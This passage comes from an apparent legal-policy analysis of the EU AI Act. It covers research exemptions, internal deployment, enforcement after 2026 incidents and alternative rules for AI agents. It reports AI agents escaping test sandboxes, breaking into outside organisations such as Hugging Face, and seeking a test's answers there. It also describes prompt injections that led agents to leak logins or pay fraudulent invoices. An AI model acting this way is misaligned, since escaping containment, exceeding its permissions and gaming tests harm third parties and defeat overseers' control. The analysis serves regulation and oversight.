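| Article 2(6) | Systems and models for scientific research and development | Research must be their "sole purpose" |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service | Doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions |
| Article 3(63), the definition of a general-purpose model | Models in research, development or prototyping before release | Ends with release |
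| Recital 97 | A company's own model in purely internal processes | The process must not be essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights |

The research exemption in Article 2(6) suits universities better than AI companies, which usually train models to sell them. A company might rely on the exemption for a prototype it never means to release. Even then, the Commission could ask whether the prototype helped to train or program a commercial product. If it did, research was hardly its sole purpose.

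Article 2(8) and the definition of a model are more useful to developers. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the Act's definitions together leave a gap. A model still in research isn't a general-purpose model in the Act's sense, and a company that hasn't placed it on the market isn't its provider. The duties to evaluate, secure and report on the model would then apply to nobody.

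### What points the other way

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. This duty seems to apply before release, since the word "development" would otherwise add very little. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model before first releasing it and manage its risks throughout its lifecycle. The duty to notify the Commission about the compute threshold can also arise before training ends.

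The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on model duties treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, in which it learns from most of its data. The lifecycle includes later development by the same provider. The Commission repeated this position after the summer's incidents, stating that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Code of Practice follows the same approach and expects signatories to run lighter tests at set points during development, for example after a certain amount of training.

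These texts are easiest to reconcile with the exclusions when a model eventually goes on sale. The company in the example can't ignore risk until September and then write an assessment overnight, because releasing the model makes the company answerable for how it was developed. It is less clear whether the Commission could intervene in May, when the company might still cancel the release. The lifecycle argument depends on a release, so it doesn't apply to a model that never goes on sale.

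### Internal use

Recital 97 is the closest the Act comes to a rule on internal deployment, where a company uses a model for its own work before or instead of selling it. If the engineers' coding agent helps build the assistant the retailer pays for, the company could argue that the agent isn't essential, since the engineers could manage with an older model. That argument would be much weaker if the unreleased model ran the live assistant's safety filters.

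The Commission's guidelines count essential internal use as placing a model on the market. That reading is useful, but it fits poorly with the definition, which refers to supplying a model to the EU market. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can argue that it hasn't supplied the model to anyone.

The recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read broadly, this covers the most capable models even when a company uses them only internally. Read narrowly, it covers only models that already meet the Act's definition, and the recital's next sentence again excludes models in research and prototyping before release. The narrow reading fits the articles better, but the broad one better addresses the danger, since a company can run thousands of copies of an agent internally, with access to its most sensitive systems, without ever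 selling the agent.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two models had left an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched that month, and a more capable research prototype, which it never intended to release and has since deactivated.

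The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Of the three models involved, only the newest, an internal research model, stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

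According to Soares, Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a security test. These incidents don't show how often agents escape, but they show that it has happened at three leading developers and that the affected organisations had no part in the tests.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and had sent its first requests for information to providers of advanced models by the end of that month. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Virkkunen said the other topics were outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic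 over the hacks. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Commission's response that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had made no finding against OpenAI or Anthropic.

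### The argument that testing is exempt

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he also called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as the company putting it into service.

The plainest reading of Article 2(8) supports him. The article excludes "any" research, testing or development before release, and makes no exception for tests that go wrong. An article also outranks a recital, a guideline or a voluntary code. To rely on the exclusion, a company would need to show that the model had not reached the EU market, that it was testing or developing the model, and that it had not planned a real-world trial. OpenAI could probably show all of this for its prototype, at least if it had no commercial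 use for the prototype.

An unnamed Commission official, by contrast, told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why regulators should care, but it doesn't identify a legal duty. An escape may harm European customers, as the one at Hugging Face did, without anyone supplying the model to them commercially. The Commission has at least three better arguments.

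### Was the model already on the market?

Article 2(8) exempts only activity before release, so a company can't rely on it for tests on a model it already sells. Dates therefore matter in the OpenAI incident. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July. According to the forum post *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, the agents began trying to escape that same day and started hacking Hugging Face on 11 July.

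The Commission would need to show that Sol was available in the EU by then and played a real part in the intrusion. OpenAI could reply that it tested Sol without the usual safeguards, so the tested version wasn't the product it sold. That reply is weak because the duties cover the model itself as well as the filters around it. A better defence is that the prototype would have broken in without Sol. OpenAI's technical report describes the prototype as the main driver of the intrusion.

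The Commission might answer that the prototype and a released model came from the same pre-training run. Under its guidelines, further development by the same company would then count as part of the released model's lifecycle. The Commission can demand OpenAI's training records, which could confirm whether the two share that origin.

For Anthropic, the Commission would have to compare each test's date with the release date of the model involved. The earliest incidents were in April. The internal research model raises the same problem as OpenAI's prototype.

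### Did the tests take place in the real world?

Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did act on real systems. However, Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. A hospital trying out a triage tool on patients would fit that definition. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on healthcare AI, similarly suggests that technical checks unrelated to a tool's clinical purpose may still count as development.

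The Commission would have to persuade a court that the agents' actions matter more than the company's plan. This would be difficult in Anthropic's case, because nobody at Anthropic knew that the test environment was connected to the internet. It would be easier in OpenAI's case, because a company that knows models are reaching the internet from its simulation has less reason to call what follows a laboratory test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that after another alert on 27 June, staff decided the test could continue.

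If the Commission won on this point, the Article 2(8) exclusion would not apply, but the Commission would still have to show that the model chapter covers a model still in research.

### Do the duties run through development?

The Commission's most promising argument concerns a company's obligations for the models it has already released. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

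OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models and have signed the Code. If those models carry systemic risk, as the Commission evidently assumes, each company must protect them and the infrastructure they run on. During the OpenAI incident, the agents also gained high-level access to part of the company's own cloud systems, according to Constantin. If that access put a released model at risk of theft or tampering, OpenAI may have breached its duty to secure that model, whether or not the Act covers the prototype. The Commission would need to show that the systems were connected in this way and that ordinary precautions would have kept them apart. In its defence, OpenAI would have to show either that its released models were out of reach or that its security was adequate although it failed.

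This argument would be weaker against Anthropic, which ran its tests on infrastructure without access to its sensitive internal systems. In that case, the Commission would have to rely more on the word "development" in Article 55 and show that a competent risk assessment would have included checking the test environment's internet connection. It would also have to explain why this duty applies despite Article 2(8).

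The timing of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents is another obstacle, because they happened before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August. The companies could object to being fined for earlier conduct, so the Commission would be safer relying on failures that continued into the autumn.

Legal experts haven't agreed on an answer. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". MLex reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers were asking whether the Act needed an update to cover testing.

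### Reporting and remedies

The duty to report incidents depends on the same questions. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report, but warns that it may not require one for future incidents. One reason for concern is that the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so an agent's escape may not count if it damages nothing, even though it shows just as clearly that the company's containment failed.

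OpenAI did file a report about another case, in which agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nothing was stolen and that no deadline obviously applied. According to Bot Mutiny, the Act's Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, is concerned that many incidents go unreported.

The Commission's strongest remedies are also suited to products on sale. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these remedies do little about a prototype that customers never had. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggests that regulators could instead require measures such as limits on internet access until the company fixes the problem. That would address the cause of these incidents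 much more directly than a recall.

The rules also give developers a questionable incentive to keep their most capable models in-house. A company that releases such a model has to assess it, secure it and report on it, but can argue that it owes none of this if it keeps the model for its own engineers. The AI Office is at least preparing to look further inside companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise it on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

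## What would fit general-purpose systems and agents better?

Rules based on what an agent can do without anyone's approval would fit agents better than the present tiers. Legislators should add such rules but keep the tiers, because a list of uses is still the best tool against unfair decisions about people.

Suppose the furniture retailer buys a general office agent that can send email and pay suppliers. The agent's provider, a start-up that uses another company's model, has excluded every Annex III use. Three things then go wrong:

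- A manager has the agent rank forty applicants, and it rejects 35 of them by email after marking down people with career gaps.
- A fraudster emails an invoice that contains hidden instructions, and the agent pays €4,800.
- A criminal with his own subscription uses the agent to break into a hospital's network.

The second case resembles a real attack that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe, in which an agent read hidden instructions on a webpage and sent its user's login details to a stranger's server.

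Under the current rules, the retailer may have a provider's duties for the rejections. If the model carries systemic risk, its developer must reduce the risk of hacking. But no tier requires anyone to check whether the agent accepts fake invoices. A better design would cover more of these harms, let providers know their duties before sale, remain affordable for small firms, and give authorities something they can check.

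### More entries in Annex III

The Act's own answer to new risks is to extend the list of high-risk uses. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The text in EU AI Act's *Article 7*, a page on an independent website about the law, sets two conditions:

- Providers intend the systems for use in one of Annex III's eight areas.
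- The systems pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the systems already on the list.

For the second condition, the Commission must consider eleven criteria. Some would count in favour of listing the office agent, such as how autonomously it acts and how hard its actions are to reverse. The agent's benefits would count against listing it, as would any laws that already prevent the harm effectively.

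The first condition is the main obstacle. Sending email and making payments are not among Annex III's eight areas, and an entry for "general-purpose agents" would extend far beyond those areas. The Commission could add only a narrower use. For example, an entry might cover agents that make payments from a person's bank account without approval, because the Commission's draft classification guidelines treat bank accounts as an essential private service. That would protect someone whose personal agent pays her rent, but probably not the retailer, because it pays suppliers from a business account.

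Critics doubt that more entries would help with general-purpose systems, because whether a new entry applied would still depend on the provider's intention. This objection is weaker for payments than for hiring. A start-up can plausibly deny that it intends its agent to rank applicants, but if it has built a payment tool, it cannot plausibly deny that it intends the agent to make payments. New entries would therefore work best for uses that require the provider to build a special function.

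New Annex III entries would be expensive for small firms, because each entry brings the full set of high-risk duties. They would also come late, since Article 7 applies to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027.

### Tiers based on capability

A capability tier would depend on how well a system performs dangerous tasks, whatever use its provider intends. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models already works roughly this way, but it uses training compute as a substitute for direct tests. For agents, an authority could go further and test the whole product with its tools connected. An agent that completed, say, half of a set of hacking tasks would need stricter safeguards.

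This would address the attack on the hospital, but not the other two harms. A weak model can rank applicants unfairly, and a more capable one may be better at recognising a fake invoice.

Tests can also misclassify agents. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. It would find 18 dangerous agents and miss two, and 98 harmless agents would face strict duties. Results can also depend on the tester's budget. Gardhouse and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when evaluators gave them larger budgets.

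A regulator could reduce these errors by using a cheap test to choose which agents need a thorough one. But the start-up might not learn its duties until the agent was almost finished, and an update to the underlying model could change them. Testing also requires rare skills. METR, which mostly evaluates the dangers of advanced models acting as agents, employs about 30 people for that work alone, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. It would be much cheaper for the model's developer to test once with common tools than for every start-up to test its own product, but the developer could miss dangers from an unusual tool.

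### Tiers based on permissions and autonomy

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, so the law should address more than the model or system alone. They cite a 2025 proposal by Kevin Feng and others for levels of autonomy. *AI Agents Under EU Law* mentions a similar OECD classification, which also accounts for an agent's field of use and the scale of its effects.

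A legal version could look like this:

| Level | What the agent can do without approval | Possible duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read files and write drafts | Transparency only |
| 2 | Take steps that are easy to undo, such as moving an internal meeting | Logs and a way to stop the agent |
| 3 | Take steps that are hard to undo, such as emailing outsiders or paying | Spending limits and tests with hostile messages, as well as the level 2 duties |
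| 4 | Widen its own permissions or run code on other companies' computers | An outside assessment, as well as the level 3 duties |

The office agent would be at level 3. The start-up would have to test it with fake invoices and might require a person to approve payments above €500. If the start-up limited the agent to drafting emails and preparing payments, the agent would fall to level 1. Under the present tiers, the start-up can avoid high-risk duties by rewriting its usage policy, but under this system it would have to make the product safer.

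This approach would catch the fake invoice. It would help less with the rejections, because a manager could approve an unfair ranking without reading it. It would miss a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, since a chatbot that only writes text would be at the lowest level.

Customers often choose an agent's permissions after sale, so the start-up may not know what its agent can do at the retailer. The law could classify an agent by the widest permissions its provider offers and make customers responsible for any others they add. Browsers are harder to handle, because an agent with no payment tool can still pay if it can open a shop's website and use a saved card. The levels would therefore have to be based on what an agent can achieve rather than which tools it has.

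A special tier for agents might also soon become outdated. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that legislators chose a technology-neutral definition of AI systems to avoid constant updates as designs change. But a rule about payments made without approval needn't mention agents or language models, so it could last longer than a rule based on training compute.

Providers would know their duties before selling a product, and an inspector could check its permissions by using it. The costs should be manageable if the duties at level 3 stay light. Keeping them light is essential because almost every useful office agent sends email outside the company and would therefore reach level 3.

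### Duties on the company

The law could also regulate the developer as a whole, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) partly does. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

SB 53 covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. All of them must publish a report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also, among other duties, write a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks under it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that these reports are public, whereas the EU requires similar disclosures to regulators.

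SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, in part, as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) refers to risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the law covers internal use much more clearly than the EU Act does.

For the office agent, SB 53 would apply at most to the company that trained the model. The fake invoice and the rejections are far too small to count as catastrophic, and the attack on the hospital would count only if it were severe enough. The start-up would have no duties under the law. This keeps costs low for small firms, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that smaller companies can also develop or deploy highly capable agents.

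Defenders can reply that few small companies can afford to train such a model. That is a good reason to regulate large developers for the dangers of their models, but those rules don't cover the start-up's decision to let an agent pay strangers. The compute threshold is also too high to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, supports starting with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models. But California may soon go beyond transparency. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

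On 18 November, California published recommendations for stricter AI rules. Under these, the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent tests throughout development and use, and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor Newsom had already signed laws on independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

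The new recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Congress could still intervene, and a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

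California's experience suggests that regulating companies doesn't remove the need for common standards. The EU's Code of Practice also lets each company set its own limits on acceptable risk, a weakness that California now wants to fix.

### Continuous monitoring

The most ambitious alternative is to monitor how people use a system continuously instead of relying on one classification before sale. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that regulators maintain "ongoing visibility" into how agents behave, because pre-release reports can miss risks that appear in use. They also suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information the Act already requires.

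Large providers already sort conversations automatically for their usage studies, and the start-up could use the same method to look for Annex III uses. If it sampled 10,000 of a million monthly tasks and found 12 that ranked job applicants, the monthly total would probably be about 1,200. The law could then give the start-up three months to block this use or begin meeting the high-risk duties.

This would reveal any gap between the usage policy and what customers do. It might also catch repeated fraud or hacking, though often only after the first victim was harmed. But it would make duties less predictable, because the start-up's classification could change when its customers used the system differently. The three-month period would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

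Privacy is a more serious concern, because the retailer may not want software to inspect its emails about applicants, even if the start-up reports only totals. The check could run inside the retailer's own account and send out only the count. That wouldn't help with agents that customers run on their own computers, where the provider may receive no logs.

Authorities would also need people who can interpret the results. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its powers over models. Gardhouse and colleagues report that senior technical posts at the AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK institute. Because another company made the model, a national authority would normally supervise the start-up's agent. Every member state would therefore need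 people with similar skills.

### The case for keeping the list of uses

The use-based tiers should stay because they cover some harmful systems that other tiers would miss. Consider a small credit-scoring model from 2015 that can't send emails or hack a hospital, and that a firm with ten employees could have built. Tiers based on capability, permissions or company size would not impose strict duties on it, although it could lead lenders to unfairly refuse loans to thousands of people. Annex III covers it because lenders use it to assess people's creditworthiness.

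Discrimination is also easier to test for once the use is known. A recruitment company can check whether applicants' names affect their ranking, but nobody can run an equally useful test on a general ability to rank things, because ranking by age is fine for sofas but usually not for job applicants.

Several of the Article 7 criteria make sense only for a particular use. They include whether people can avoid the outcome and whether they have much less power than the deployer. Gasiola and colleagues add that the Act prioritizes a harm's severity over its probability. Severity also depends on the use, since a bad ranking is more harmful when it deprives someone of a job than when it shows a shopper the wrong sofa first.

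Providers can manipulate the present classification by excluding uses on paper, as critics say. Companies could also manipulate the alternatives, for instance by designing an agent to score just below a capability limit or moving a model into a subsidiary with little revenue. The weakness of intended purpose is a reason to check it against other evidence, but it doesn't show that other tests are harder to cheat.

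The table summarises how each approach would handle the office agent:

| Approach | Harm it catches best | Duties clear before sale? | Cost to small firms | Can an authority check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More Annex III entries | Unfair decisions, if the provider intends the use | Mostly | High for listed uses | Documents easily, actual use with difficulty |
| Capability | Hacking | Only after tests | High, unless the model's developer does the tests | Yes, with experts and computing power |
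| Permissions and autonomy | Fake invoices | Yes | Moderate | Yes, by testing the product |
| Company duties | Hacking with catastrophic effects | Yes | Low | Partly, through reports and audits |
| Continuous monitoring | Listed uses that the provider excluded | No | Moderate to high | Yes for online services, hardly for agents on customers' computers |

Permissions and autonomy are the best criteria for regulating agents because inspectors can test them and providers control them. They wouldn't replace the Act's list of uses or its rules for advanced models, which address different harms.

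### What the Commission can do without new legislation

The Commission could improve the present system considerably without changing the Act's main text. It could use its final classification guidelines to state whether a provider that excludes hiring as a use must also make its agent refuse to rank applicants, and its guidelines on Article 25 to explain when the retailer becomes the provider. Neither document can create new duties, but both would show companies how the Commission expects to apply the existing ones.

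Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to give developers of the most advanced models guidance on agents as well. They ask which uses of its model in agents a developer must foresee, how it should reduce the risk of losing control, and who must deal with dangers that arise only when several agents interact. The last question is the hardest because each developer may see only part of the interaction.

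The Commission can change the law itself through delegated acts, but only within limits. Besides adding uses under Article 7, it can add or modify the conditions for the exemption in Article 6(3), according to its classification draft. It could specify that an agent that sends rejections on its own is never performing a merely preparatory task. This would close a possible loophole for hiring agents, but it wouldn't affect the office agent unless hiring was among its intended purposes.

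Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list in Annex III every year, and the European Parliament and Council explain that the review also covers the bans in Article 5. A review does not change the rules by itself, but it could supply missing evidence. The Commission could ask the largest providers to count Annex III uses with the methods from their own usage studies, and ask employers which tools they use to choose staff. Without such figures, it is hard to tell how common excluded uses are.

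### What needs an amendment

Only Parliament and the Council can add a ninth area to Annex III, create tiers for permissions, or require monitoring of agents outside the high-risk tier. Only they can change the rule that lets a provider refuse to help customers once it has excluded high-risk uses.

EU legislators can act fairly quickly. They adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. But the Commission may not be eager to reopen the Act again. Soares reported that when journalists asked in September about slowing AI development, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

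A limited amendment might have the best chance of passing, and the new ban in Article 5(1a) offers a model. Legislators could require reasonable safeguards in any system that can make payments or send messages without approval, if outsiders can foreseeably and repeatedly take control of it. The rule wouldn't have to require a filter that stops every hidden instruction, which providers would say no filter can do. Even when the filter failed, a spending limit and human approval of new payees would prevent most of the damage.
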